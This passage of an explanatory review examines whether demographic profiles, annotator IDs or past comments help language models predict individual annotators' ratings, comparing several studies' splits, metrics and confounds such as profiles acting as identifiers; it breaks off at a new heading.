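The five most similar comments gave the best result by a wide margin, and about three quarters of such comments contained none of the four types of disclosure. Each additional comment was less relevant to the post, and macro-F1 fell from 62.6 with five similar comments to 59.2 with thirty, about the same as with thirty random ones.

A similar comment can help in two ways. It may show how this user judges disputes about, say, wedding invitations, or it may show how people generally judge them. Lee and Goldwasser (2025), in *SOLAR*, provide some evidence about the difference. They took eight of the forum's most active users, each with at least 1,782 verdicts, and prompted GPT-4o to predict their verdicts on other posts. They also scored the predictions separately on controversial posts, where less than 70% of users agreed with the majority. These are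 macro-F1 scores:

| Comments in the prompt | All posts | Controversial posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random comments by random users | 72.2 | 52.7 |
| Random comments by the same user | 75.0 | 55.4 |
| The same user's comments on similar posts | 76.8 | 55.7 |

Using the right person's comments added nearly 3 points on both sets of posts. Choosing that person's comments on similar posts added another 1.8 points overall but only 0.3 on controversial posts, where knowing the person should matter most. These comments may therefore help largely by showing how people usually judge such disputes. Giving the model other people's comments on similar disputes would test this directly, but neither study reports such a test.

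Lee and Goldwasser also tried selecting past comments by values instead of subject. They had a language model identify which values were in conflict in each post, such as personal freedom and respect for authority, and then picked comments in which the user had weighed similar values. This raised macro-F1 to 78.1 overall and 60.6 on controversial posts, so the users' past judgments evidently contained something personal that carried over to new disputes. But the eight users had thousands of verdicts each, so this was very far from a test on new annotators.

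Both studies found gains in predicting how known users judge new posts. They don't show that a model could use what it learns from some users' demographic statements to predict the verdicts of other users with similar demographics.

In an appendix, Henderson and colleagues did test new users, on posts that could also appear in the training data. Accuracy was 85.4% or 85.5% with each of the four types of disclosure, and macro-F1 was 82.5 or 82.6. Comments about food and meals, from a separate grouping by topic, did just as well as demographic ones, although only 23% of users had five such comments. The appendix gives no result without comments for comparison, but such similar scores suggest that the model again relied mostly on the posts.

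## Llama 3 fine-tuned on five rating tasks

In 2025, Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographics improve predictions for new annotators over a text-only baseline, which none of the studies described so far does. They covered five tasks and used the same model under both the instance split and the annotator split. Demographic attributes improved predictions for known annotators on every task but made almost no difference for new annotators.

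### Five datasets with four attributes in common

The researchers combined five existing datasets into a collection called DEMO:

| Task | What people judged | Labels | Texts | Annotators | Annotations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intimacy | How intimate a tweet is | 1 to 5 | 1,993 | 261 | 12,516 |
| Offensiveness | How offensive a Reddit comment is | 1 to 5 | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 |
| Politeness | How polite an email is | 1 to 5 | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 |
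| Safety | Whether a chatbot conversation is harmful | Yes, unsure, no | 350 | 104 | 36,400 |
| Sentiment | How negative or positive a tweet is | 1 to 5 | 14,071 | 1,481 | 60,654 |
| Total | | | 21,632 | 2,614 | 147,648 |

The datasets record different attributes of their annotators, so the researchers kept the four that all five include: age, gender, race and education. They made the categories consistent where they could, but the safety data has only three generations instead of narrower age groups.

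Earlier researchers had reported significant demographic effects on ratings in all five tasks. If demographic attributes don't improve predictions, the reason can't be that earlier work found no differences between the groups.

The paper gives two different numbers of safety annotators. Its overview has 104, the number left after the dataset's creators removed unreliable people, but its tables of the splits have 123 people and 43,050 annotations, exactly 350 per person. The experiments therefore seem to have included the 19 unreliable annotators, which could exaggerate the advantage of IDs on this task. A model with IDs can learn that somebody gives the same answer to every conversation, but it can't learn this from the person's age and race.

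### 1,200 training runs

Under each split, about 70% of the texts or people went into training, 10% into a validation set for choosing settings, and 20% into the test set:

| Task | Instance split: test texts | Instance split: test annotations | Annotator split: training people | Annotator split: test people | Annotator split: test annotations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intimacy | 399 | 2,490 | 182 | 53 | 2,540 |
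| Offensiveness | 300 | 2,610 | 183 | 53 | 2,636 |
| Politeness | 744 | 4,999 | 354 | 102 | 5,042 |
| Safety | 70 | 8,610 | 86 | 25 | 8,750 |
| Sentiment | 2,815 | 12,133 | 1,036 | 297 | 12,162 |

For each combination of task, input format and split, the researchers picked one of four learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the weights, and trained the model 30 times with different random seeds. With five tasks, four formats and two splits, that makes 1,200 runs. The seed determines, for example, the order of the training examples, so averaging over 30 runs removes most of the random variation from training.

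### Known annotators

Orlikowski and colleagues published their scores as plots without listing the values, so the order of the results is clearer than their exact size. On new texts by known annotators, the order was the same for all five tasks:

- Adding the four attributes raised macro-F1 above the text-only baseline.
- Adding the ID raised it much more.
- Adding both did about as well as adding the ID alone.

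As in the 2023 study, each annotator's training labels already reflect any effect of the person's demographic groups, so the third result doesn't show that demographics are irrelevant to how people rate.

The ID helped here even though it was only a number written in front of the text. The same format made predictions worse for Deng and colleagues and for Fleisig and colleagues, who used much smaller models. Llama 3 8B's larger size may make it better at connecting an arbitrary number with a way of rating, but differences in data and training methods could also explain the result.

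The researchers repeated part of this experiment with Mistral 7B, a model of similar size from another developer. They used two tasks, intimacy and offensiveness, and ten seeds. The scores varied more between runs, but attributes again helped a little and IDs helped much more. They also tried Qwen2.5 but couldn't get stable results with the same settings. They didn't test either model on new annotators, so the null result there comes only from Llama 3.

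### New annotators

Under the annotator split, adding attributes, IDs or both improved only negligibly on the text-only baseline in all five tasks. This was predictable for IDs, but the researchers were surprised that attributes didn't help more. The same four attributes had helped with known annotators, so the researchers expected them to help predict a new person's ratings at least somewhat.

They attribute this to the model having used profiles to identify individual annotators. In the instance split, most of the gain from attributes came from annotators whose profile was unique in the test set.

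With new annotators, every fine-tuned model, including the text-only one, beat zero-shot prompting of Llama 3 on all five tasks. On offensiveness, the text-only model did slightly worse than prompting when the comments were new but better when the annotators were new, probably because its training data included the same comments with other people's ratings. The researchers also chose a higher learning rate for it under the annotator split, which may have contributed.

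A model fine-tuned on other people's labels can therefore be the best available predictor of a new person's labels without any information about that person. The text-only baseline shows that the improvement over the prompted model came from learning how people in general rate such texts. Without that baseline, someone comparing the fine-tuned model with attributes to the prompted model might credit the clear improvement to demographics.

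### Reproducing disagreement

Orlikowski and colleagues also tested whether attributes and IDs help a model reproduce the spread of ratings for a text. They split each task's test texts at the median entropy of their ratings. Entropy is zero if everyone gives the same rating and highest if ratings are spread evenly over the scale, so the upper half contains the texts people disagreed about most.

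For each text they then measured the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and the actual ratings. This is the average number of scale points by which the predicted ratings would have to move to match the actual distribution. To calculate it for equal numbers of predicted and actual ratings, sort both lists, pair them in order and average the differences. The eight ratings of the Reddit comment in the opening example were 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 5, which gives these distances for some possible predictions:

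| Predictions for the eight annotators | Correct | Wasserstein distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 for everybody | 3 of 8 | 1.0 |
| 3 for the men, 1 for the women | 4 of 8 | 0.5 |
| The right set of ratings, but each assigned to the wrong person | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| Every rating right | 8 of 8 | 0 |

On texts with high disagreement, the predictions came closer to the actual distribution when the input included attributes, and closest when it included IDs. The input format made much less difference on texts where people mostly agreed. With IDs, the predictions were almost equally close to the actual distribution for high- and low-disagreement texts on every task except offensiveness.

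Part of this improvement is automatic, because a text-only model gives everybody the same rating for a text and so can't match a wide distribution. For the Reddit comment, no single rating would bring the distance below 1. A model with attributes or IDs can give different people different ratings, which may reduce the distance even if it assigns the ratings to the wrong people. The higher macro-F1 shows that many of the assignments were right for IDs, but the evidence is weaker for attributes, which raised macro-F1 less.

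This analysis used the instance split, so all the annotators were known. It doesn't show that profiles would reproduce the disagreement among new people.

### How much can 25 people show?

The safety test for new annotators has 8,750 annotations from 25 people. The sample size is closer to 25 for testing whether attributes carry over from one set of people to another.

All 30 runs probably used the same test annotators. Orlikowski and colleagues list a single set of counts for the annotator split, such as 53 people who rated 1,274 of the offensiveness comments, and a different 53 people would almost certainly have rated a different number. The paper also doesn't mention choosing new people for each run. If the annotators were the same, the published 95% confidence intervals show how much the scores vary with training, but not how much they would vary with different test annotators.

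The earlier example gives an idea of how much this could matter. In it, group effects account for 5% of the variance around the text means and person effects for 25%. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and a model already knows every text mean and both group effects exactly. Using the group effect g then reduces the mean squared error for a person with person effect p by about

g² + 2gp

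The remaining parts of the label nearly cancel out over the person's many texts. Since p is zero on average, the average gain is g², or 5 points on the scale where the variance is 100, but individual gains vary far more than that. For someone in the stricter group who is stricter than the group's average by a typical amount, the gain is 27 points. If they are more lenient than that average by the same amount, using the group effect makes the predictions worse by 17 points.

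A test set averages these gains and losses, so the result depends on who is in it. The next table shows the range that would contain 95% of the measured gains if the researchers drew the test annotators again and again:

| Task | Test annotators | Measured gain when the true gain is 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 25 | −3.8 to 13.8 |
| Intimacy | 53 | −1.2 to 11.2 |
| Offensiveness | 53 | −1.2 to 11.2 |
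| Politeness | 102 | 0.5 to 9.5 |
| Sentiment | 297 | 2.4 to 7.6 |

Even this ideal model would show no gain, or a loss, in about 13% of draws on the safety data, but almost never on the sentiment data. An unlucky draw of test annotators could therefore explain the missing gain on safety, but it's a poor explanation for missing gains on all five tasks at once. Of the five results, sentiment is the hardest to attribute to bad luck and safety is the easiest, even though safety has the second-largest number of test annotations.

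If the true gain were 1 point instead of 5, the range for sentiment would be about −0.2 to 2.2, so none of the five tests could reliably detect an effect that small. The real tests are probably less sensitive than calculated, because macro-F1 can miss small adjustments.

Another problem is that some demographic groups have few test annotators. The offensiveness annotators match the US population by race, so only about seven of the 53 test annotators are likely to be Black. Even if the model had learned exactly how Black annotators differ from White ones, its score would depend heavily on those seven people.

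The researchers could have reduced the uncertainty from the choice of test annotators, without any extra training, by drawing a new set for each of the 30 runs. Nearly everyone in the dataset would then have been in the test set at least once. For the safety task, this would have raised the number of people tested from 25 to about 123 and cut that uncertainty by more than half.

### How much the gain varies between splits

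Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, drew 1,400 new splits from a dataset of hate speech ratings. In each split, none of the comments or annotators in the test set appeared in the training set. They trained a small classifier with and without demographics and measured the difference in AUC. For two labels, AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "hateful" annotation than to a randomly chosen "not hateful" one, expressed here as a percentage.

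How much demographics helped depended on the split. Adding them raised the AUC from 64.7 to 66.0 in one split but left it at 92.3 in another. The split that improved had little disagreement in its training data and a great deal in its test data, and Cai and Zafarani found the same tendency across all 1,400 splits. They interpret this to mean that consistent training labels make group patterns easier to learn, while divisive test comments leave more for those patterns to explain.

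Four properties of a split together explained only 19% of the variation in the gain: disagreement in training, disagreement in testing, the amount of training data, and how many of the test profiles also occur in training. The rest must come from other differences between the splits, presumably including which people were in the test set, and from chance in training. A researcher who had used only one of these splits could have concluded either that demographics help or that they don't, depending on the split.

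All five tasks gave null results for Llama 3, and each task has its own annotators and its own split, so the results are unlikely to be an accident of one split. But the narrow confidence intervals around each score shouldn't be read as the uncertainty about new people in general.

### No usable effect or no effect at all

The experiment supports the conclusion that Llama 3 learned no usable effect of age, gender, race and education from these annotators, but it doesn't show that such effects are absent. Orlikowski and colleagues similarly suggest that their results may reflect the small size of the effects more than a basic inability of language models to learn them.

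The effects do seem to exist. Pei and Jurgens found significant differences by race and age in the same offensiveness ratings. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of variation between people rating the same text that a single attribute can explain. The largest share was 2.6% for the dataset that contains the offensiveness ratings and 1.7% for DICES, the source of the safety ratings. The example above assumes 5% for the whole profile.

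Some effects may also be too complicated to learn from so few people. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) reports that neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect on safety ratings, but together they had a strong one. Women reported fewer safety risks than men among Asian raters, but more among White and South Asian raters. A model that learned one adjustment for all women would miss this difference. To learn a separate adjustment for each combination of race and gender, it would need enough people in each, and the training split of the safety data has only 86 people.

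Estimating even simple demographic effects adds error. Suppose a model estimates a separate adjustment for each category of each attribute. In the running example, each independent adjustment adds about 26/N points to the mean squared error, where N is the number of people in training. Wang and colleagues count three genders, six races, ten age groups and five levels of education in the offensiveness data, which makes 20 independent adjustments (one fewer than the number of categories for each attribute). With 183 training annotators, these adjustments add about 3 points of error, more than half of the 5 points that a perfect model would remove. With the 1,036 people in the sentiment data, the same 20 adjustments would add about half a point. A model would add less error if it kept its adjustments for rare categories small, or if it already had useful information about the groups from pretraining.

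Training on more people might therefore reveal an effect that Llama 3 couldn't learn here. A similar experiment by Cai and Zafarani provides some evidence. They fine-tuned a smaller Llama model, with one billion parameters, using LoRA, a prediction head and the same way of writing the profile before the text. They trained it on 5,538 people, about 30 times as many as in the offensiveness data, and tested it on 2,127 new people and new comments. Demographics improved the scores very little, raising AUC from 87.05 to 87.54 and macro-F1 from 76.4 to 77.1. Even this gain may not be real, because the scores are averages over five runs on one split, without confidence intervals, and a different model in the same experiment did slightly worse with demographics.

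A more capable model might also make better use of a profile. Llama 3 8B was strong for its size when the researchers began, but it is far behind current models. Greater size alone doesn't seem to be enough, though. Wang and colleagues prompted nine models with up to 122 billion parameters to predict individual offensiveness labels. Their average balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracies for each label, was 0.587 without profiles and 0.589 with them. It was 0.588 when the models were asked to reason about how the annotator's group might react to the text.

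Wang and colleagues argue that the value of demographics shows up when predictions are averaged, but not in tests on individuals. Their fine-tuned models had an F1 on individual labels of 0.357 without profiles and 0.355 with them. But adding profiles reduced the mean squared error for the share of all annotators who find a text offensive from 0.120 to 0.095, and to 0.075 with explicit reasoning.

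This improvement may have little to do with how groups differ. Without profiles, a model predicts the same answer for everyone who rates a text, so its estimate of the share who say "yes" is always 0% or 100%. If 40% of people find a text offensive and the model predicts "no" for everyone, the squared error is 0.16. If adding profiles makes it predict "yes" for 30% of people, the error falls to 0.01, whoever those 30% are. Giving each annotator somebody else's profile would show how much of the improvement comes from this variation alone.

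A separate result is better evidence that the models had learned something about groups. Wang and colleagues had the models state whether each annotator's group would find a text more or less offensive than people in general. With explicit reasoning, these answers tracked the groups' actual tendencies across a dataset better than predictions made without profiles. In predicting a group's reaction to a particular text beyond its general tendency, the prompted models beat chance by less than 4 percentage points, and the fine-tuned models did not beat it.

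Orlikowski and colleagues advise against using current language models to reproduce how individuals from particular social groups perceive texts, especially without examples of those individuals' own ratings. Their experiment supports this advice for models that learn from a few hundred annotators in the United States, using four broad attributes. Someone with a dataset of that size has no reason to expect a demographic profile to improve predictions for a new annotator. The researchers also doubt that models can simulate participants in surveys and experiments, though their evidence there is less direct. They note that results could differ for the distribution of answers in a group, which they didn't try to predict for new people.

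## Demographic profiles that identify a single annotator

Age, gender, race and education improved Llama 3's predictions for known annotators but not for new ones. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using the profiles to identify individual annotators. Only one annotator in the intimacy data is a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with no more than a high-school education. A model can learn from his training labels how people with this description rate tweets, which might be as more intimate than others do. That helps it predict his other ratings, even if the tendency has nothing to do with his demographics.

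### More profiles than people

The standardised categories, excluding "unknown", are three genders, ten races, twelve age groups and four levels of education. They allow 3 × 10 × 12 × 4 = 1,440 profiles, while the intimacy data has 261 annotators and the offensiveness data has 262. If every profile were equally likely, about 83% of the offensiveness annotators would have a unique profile.

Real annotators are concentrated in far fewer profiles than that. Sixteen of the 261 intimacy annotators are White women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, and the ten most common profiles cover 85 people, about a third of the total. Many other profiles still belong to only one person.

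Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) give a formula for this in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*. If a share p of the population has a certain profile, the chance that a person with that profile is the only one among n randomly chosen people is

(1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>

If one person in 1,000 has a profile, an annotator with that profile has a 77% chance of being the only one among 262 annotators, but a 23% chance among the 1,481 in the sentiment data. A profile can therefore be unique in a dataset because it is rare in the population or because the dataset is small.

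Sometimes a single attribute identifies an annotator, or nearly identifies one. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) note in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* that the sentiment data has one non-binary annotator and two Middle Eastern annotators. More often, each attribute is common and only the combination is unique. The offensiveness data, for example, has only one White man aged 25 to 29 with no more than a high-school education.

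### Gains for unique and frequent profiles

If the model uses profiles as IDs, attributes should help most with annotators whose profile nobody shares. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this with the models they had already trained under the instance split:

1. Find the annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education is unique in the test set. Under this split every annotator is in both the training and the test data, so these profiles are also unique in training.
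2. Find the annotators who have one of the n most frequent profiles.
3. Calculate macro-F1 separately for each group, for the text-only model and for the model with attributes, and average it over the 30 training runs.
4. Compare the gain from attributes in the two groups.

They chose n so that the two groups would have similar numbers of people. The sentiment data was an exception, because its most common profile alone covers more people than all the unique profiles together. These are the resulting groups:

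| Task | Annotators | People with the most common profile | Profiles in the frequent group (n) | People in the frequent group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intimacy | 261 | 16 | 5 | 53 |
| Offensiveness | 262 | 17 | 5 | 48 |
| Politeness | 506 | 24 | 5 | 97 |
| Safety | 123 | 6 | 3 | 17 |
| Sentiment | 1,481 | 86 | 1 | 86 |

Roughly a fifth of the annotators have a unique demographic profile on intimacy, offensiveness and politeness, about a seventh on safety, and less than 6% on sentiment.

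Attributes improved predictions most for annotators with unique profiles. The gains for those with frequent profiles were neither consistent nor substantial, and a shortage of labels doesn't explain this. In the intimacy data, the 16 young women contributed about 540 training labels in total, while an annotator with a unique profile contributed about 34. A pattern the women shared should therefore have been easier to learn than one annotator's habits.

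Orlikowski and colleagues conclude that the model isn't learning any meaningful relationship between attributes and labels. Their test supports this conclusion less well than it supports the first half of their explanation, that profiles work as IDs. In the earlier example, where group effects account for 5% of the variance and person effects for 25%, attributes would explain 30% for annotators with unique profiles and about 7% for the frequent group on intimacy. A real group effect of that size could easily produce no consistent gain in macro-F1.

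The frequent group is also poorly suited to detecting group effects. On every task except safety, it consists entirely of White annotators. White annotators supply most of the training labels in these datasets, so a text-only model's predictions should already be fairly close to their average. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether the model learned how Black or Asian annotators differ from that average. The lack of improvement for new annotators is better evidence, because that test included people of every race.

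### Rare profiles and unusual experiences

Orlikowski and colleagues mention another possible explanation in an appendix. Many unique profiles are also rare in the population, often for social reasons. For example, women of older generations had less access to higher education. People with such profiles may have had experiences that shape their judgement more strongly. If so, the profile itself would be informative.

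A group's history can affect how its members rate a particular text. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% judged it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. But this is a difference between fairly large groups, and the explanation requires rare combinations of attributes to have strong effects. In the same study, allowing the effect of race to depend on gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised the share of variation explained by the model's fixed effects only from 28.1% to 29.7%, although other measures of predictive fit also improved.

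The safety data fits this explanation particularly poorly. It contains only one White millennial woman with a college degree, though that profile describes millions of Americans. Her profile is unique in the data because of who took part, so its uniqueness isn't evidence that her life is unusual.

Even so, comparing unique and frequent profiles can't answer the question. When only one person has a profile, the data can't separate the effect of the profile from the effect of the person, and the model would learn the combined effect equally well whatever its cause. The annotator split can't answer it either, because when a held-out annotator has a unique profile, the training data has no labels from which the model could learn that profile's effect.

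For simulated annotators, the distinction matters only if the dataset contains other people with the same rare profile. Without their ratings, the model can't learn the effect, however strong it is.

### Shuffling the profiles

Giving each annotator somebody else's profile, the control missing from Fleisig and colleagues' study, would also measure how much of Llama 3's gain comes from identification. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) developed a similar test for medical data in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*. They had many smartphone recordings from each person, and the same people could appear in the training and test data. They shuffled the diagnoses between people, giving all of one person's recordings the same new diagnosis. A classifier trained on these shuffled diagnoses can't learn about Parkinson's disease,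 but it can recognise a person's voice and repeat the diagnosis that person had in training.

With voice recordings from 22 people, classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses typically had an AUC of 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5. The classifier trained on the true diagnoses scored about the same, so it had learned little or nothing about the disease. On a screen-tapping task, the classifier trained on the true diagnoses did better than almost all those trained on shuffled ones. Classifiers became worse at recognizing individuals as the number of people grew, which suggests that demographic profiles would also be less useful for identifying annotators in larger datasets.

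An earlier paper by the same group, *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017), tested the method on simulated patients who didn't differ from healthy people. The AUC was 0.80 when the same people were in the training and test data, and 0.57 when the test used new people.

Researchers could shuffle the annotators' profiles repeatedly in the same way, retrain the model after each shuffle, and count how often the false profiles help at least as much as the real ones. A training run with attributes took Orlikowski and colleagues about 40 minutes on the intimacy data, so 100 shuffles would take less than three days on one graphics card. In their 2023 study, they shuffled annotators between groups, but only for one attribute at a time, and most of those groups were far too large to identify anybody.

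Shuffling can also hint at the role of unusual experiences. If people with rare profiles have more distinctive reactions, real profiles should help more than false ones in the unique group, because shuffling gives many unique profiles to people with more ordinary reactions. But this result would show only that people with rare profiles differ more from the average. Two people with the same rare profile might still differ from the average in opposite directions.

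### Broader categories and people with the same profile

Another test is to use coarser attributes, such as three generations instead of narrow age groups, so that fewer profiles are unique. If the gain remains, the model has probably learned a broad social pattern. If it disappears, the result is ambiguous, because merging the groups may have hidden a real difference between people in their twenties and thirties.

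Researchers could test whether narrow age groups improve predictions because age matters or because they help identify individual annotators. They could keep the three generations but randomly divide each into as many groups as it had narrow age groups. These random groups would identify people about as well as the real ones but add no information about age beyond generation. The real groups should therefore give better predictions only if age differences within a generation matter.

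The most direct way to test whether a rare profile has an effect of its own is to train the model on one person's labels and predict those of another person with the same profile. Training on the first person's labels should improve these predictions if the profile shapes judgement, but should make no difference or make them worse if the profile only serves as an ID.

The existing annotator split puts about 70% of people in training and 20% in the test set, so about 28% of all pairs should have one person in each. Researchers could score the already trained models on the test annotators from these split pairs. The smaller datasets would have few such annotators, though, and a study that held out one person from every pair would have over three times as many.

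### Why a richer profile can raise scores

Suppose demographics have no effect on ratings whatsoever, while lasting differences between individuals still account for 30% of the variance. If k known annotators share a profile, the average of their tendencies explains 30/k percent for those k people. Over the whole dataset, attributes then explain

30 × (number of different profiles ÷ number of annotators) percent

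More attributes create more profiles, so this share grows even though none of the attributes matters. The next table shows an invented dataset of 262 annotators, assuming that people are spread evenly and at random over two genders, five races, four levels of education, ten age groups and ten regions:

| Attributes in the profile | Possible profiles | Annotators with a unique profile | Variance explained for known annotators |
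| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 2 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Gender and race | 10 | 0% | 1.1% |
| Gender, race and education | 40 | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| Gender, race, education and age | 400 | 52% | 22% |
| All five | 4,000 | 94% | 29% |

For new annotators, the figure would be zero at best in every row. Real people cluster in some demographic groups, so the figure for known annotators would rise more slowly, but it would still rise. A researcher who tested only known annotators might conclude that age is by far the most important attribute, when it has only divided the annotators into groups small enough for the model to recognise individuals.

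Adding detail to profiles can make individual annotators identifiable, which is a problem for any study that tests on annotators seen in training. The survey answers that improved Fleisig and colleagues' predictions may have revealed relevant attitudes, but they also made nearly every annotator identifiable.

Because detailed profiles can identify a single annotator, they are also a privacy risk. Sweeney (2000) estimated in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* that postcode, gender and date of birth single out 87% of people in the United States. Golle later put the figure at 63% in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, using the 2000 census. Rocher and colleagues estimate that 15 attributes would single out 99.98%. The profiles in the rating datasets have no postcode or exact birth date, so a profile that is unique among 262 annotators may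 still fit thousands of Americans. But somebody who knows that a colleague took part could use the profile to find that person's ratings.

Leaving demographics out of a dataset doesn't fully prevent this kind of disclosure. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators' answers to other survey questions predicted their race and gender much better than chance.

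## Testing on new people and new texts at once

Orlikowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 on new annotators, but nearly all the texts had appeared in the training data. PERSEVAL, the evaluation framework by Lo and colleagues, uses a fully disjoint split by default, so both the annotators and the texts in its test set are new.

### Ten versions of the test

A model can know a user by traits, such as gender and education, or only by an ID. It may also get a few of the user's labels, either in the training data or after training:

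| The model knows the user by | No labels | A few labels in training | A few labels after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ID only | No | Yes | Yes |

Lo and colleagues leave out the combination of an ID without labels because it would be useless. For each of the other five combinations, the training data can either exclude the test texts or include them with other people's labels, which makes ten versions. The test set is the same in both cases.

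Only the version with traits and no labels shows whether demographics alone can predict new people's labels. Lo and colleagues ran it on four datasets with RoBERTa, which has about 125 million parameters, far fewer than Llama 3 8B. They put special tokens for each trait and for the person's ID in front of the text. A new person's ID token is untrained, so only the traits can help.

The table gives F1 in percent. For the first three datasets it is the F1 of the "ironic" or "hate speech" label, and for DICES it is macro-F1 over three labels.

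| Dataset | What people judged | Annotators | Texts excluded: text only | Texts excluded: traits | Texts included: text only | Texts included: traits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPIC | Irony in replies on social media | 74 | 55.5 | 54.2 | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| BREXIT | Hate speech in tweets | 6 | 56.7 | 55.8 | 59.2 | 58.7 |
| MHS | Hate speech in comments | 7,912 | 68.8 | 69.1 | 69.6 | 70.0 |
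| DICES | Harm in chatbot conversations | 123 | 34.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 | 45.3 |

On new texts, traits lowered the score by about a point on EPIC and BREXIT and raised it by 0.3 points on MHS. Lo and colleagues don't report how many times they trained each model or how much the scores varied, so differences this small could be due to chance. BREXIT also has very few people to test on.

The MHS result is more informative because of the dataset's size. Its profiles also include income and political ideology, which Orlikowski and colleagues didn't have. Even so, traits added less than half a point whether or not the comments were new. Cai and Zafarani's small Llama model gained about as little from traits on new people and new hate speech comments.

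### The gain on the safety conversations

DICES is the exception, with traits raising macro-F1 by 6 points for new annotators on new conversations. However, Orlikowski and colleagues found a negligible gain for new annotators on the same data. Both studies seem to have included the dataset's 19 unreliable annotators.

The results conflict less when the test conditions match. Orlikowski and colleagues had all 350 conversations in both the training and the test data, so their result corresponds to PERSEVAL's version with the test texts included, where traits raised macro-F1 by only 1.3 points. Lo and colleagues also averaged F1 scores calculated separately for each user, and traits lowered that average from 44.8 to 43.9. They write that demographics improved this measure in all settings, but their table shows this decrease.

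If the 6-point gain on new conversations came from real differences between groups, it should have been at least as large when the conversations were in the training data, since group differences are easier to learn on known texts. An unusually predictable set of test users doesn't explain the pattern well either, because both tests used the same users.

The weakness of the text-only baseline is a better explanation. A model that always gives the same answer gets an F1 of zero for the other two labels, so its macro-F1 can't be higher than 33.3, however common that answer is. The text-only model scored 34.0 on new conversations, so it seems to have learned very little about what makes a conversation harmful, perhaps because DICES has so few conversations. Including the test conversations in training raised its score by 10 points but raised the score of the model with traits by only 5.3.

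With a baseline this weak, macro-F1 can rise even if a model learns nothing about the text or the person. Suppose 65% of labels are "not harmful", 30% are "harmful" and 5% are "unsure". These invented models ignore their input completely:

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers "not harmful" | 65.0% | 26.3 |
| Answers "harmful" at random 30% of the time, otherwise "not harmful" | 54.5% | 32.5 |

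The random answers raise macro-F1 by 6 points and lower accuracy by more than 10 points. Traits could have a similar effect. If the few training annotators with a given profile often answered "harmful", the model may give that answer more often for new users with the same profile, even if they don't share that tendency. Accuracy would help show whether this happened, but Lo and colleagues don't report it for these models.

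The loss function may have contributed to the gain. Lo and colleagues trained RoBERTa with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already predicts confidently and so makes rare labels matter more. Orlikowski and colleagues don't mention changing the loss. Focal loss can't explain the gain on its own, since the text-only RoBERTa presumably used it too, but it may have made the model with traits more likely to predict rare labels.

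Chance in training is harder to rule out, because Lo and colleagues may have had only one run, while Orlikowski and colleagues averaged 30. In *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025) trained a RoBERTa-based model ten times on each of four datasets. The standard deviation of macro-F1 was between 0.2 and 1.8 points on three of them and 9.8 points on the fourth, BREXIT. If scores on DICES vary as much as those on BREXIT, a 6-point difference between two single runs would not be unusual.

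Lo and colleagues don't report the number of test users, but a fifth of 123 people would be about 25. In the earlier example with that many test annotators, a true gain of 5 points could easily appear as a loss, or as a gain of more than 10. So neither study can precisely estimate how much demographics add on this dataset. Repeating the PERSEVAL test with several draws of users, several training runs and shuffled profiles would show whether any of the 6 points comes from demographics.

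### Prompted models and five labels

Lo and colleagues also prompted Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B without fine-tuning them, so every user was new to both models. They wrote a separate prompt, such as "You are Irish", for each of a user's traits and took a majority vote over the answers. Because each prompt included only one trait, the models couldn't take combinations such as race and gender into account.

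They also tried giving the models five of the user's own labels. A search model picked five texts that the user had labelled and that resembled the test text, and these went into the prompt with the user's answers. In each cell, the first F1 score is Llama's and the second is Mixtral's:

| Dataset | No information | Traits | Five labels | Five labels and traits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPIC | 52.9 / 48.7 | 48.4 / 50.7 | 54.6 / 55.3 | 54.7 / 55.4 |
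| BREXIT | 50.2 / 25.5 | 52.7 / 34.4 | 33.0 / 44.8 | 36.4 / 40.6 |
| MHS | 59.3 / 64.8 | 51.5 / 64.4 | 62.6 / 63.2 | 63.7 / 63.4 |
| MD-Agreement | 55.6 / 53.8 | – | 61.3 / 53.1 | – |
| DICES | 29.0 / 23.2 | 29.8 / 25.6 | 35.5 / 30.6 | 36.5 / 30.3 |

In Lo and colleagues' results, demographics alone improved five of the prompted models' eight scores and lowered the other three, with Llama's score on MHS falling by almost 8 points. The paper nevertheless says that demographics consistently help these models.

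Even the improvements may have little to do with who the user was. On DICES, changing the gender, generation, education or race in the prompt altered less than 1% of the labels, by the study's normalised measure. The small gains on DICES probably came from adding any demographic sentence, whatever its details, or from voting over several prompts. Lo and colleagues also counted refusals and unreadable answers as errors, so a prompt could raise the score by making the model give a readable answer more often.

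Adding five labels to the prompt helped more reliably than adding traits, improving seven of the ten scores. On DICES, the labels raised the score by 6.5 points for Llama and 7.4 for Mixtral. Once the prompt contained the labels, adding traits changed the score by about a point at most, except on BREXIT.

As with the Reddit users' comments, though, some of this gain may not be specific to the annotator. Lo and colleagues don't report results with five labels from someone else.

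### Training on a few labels

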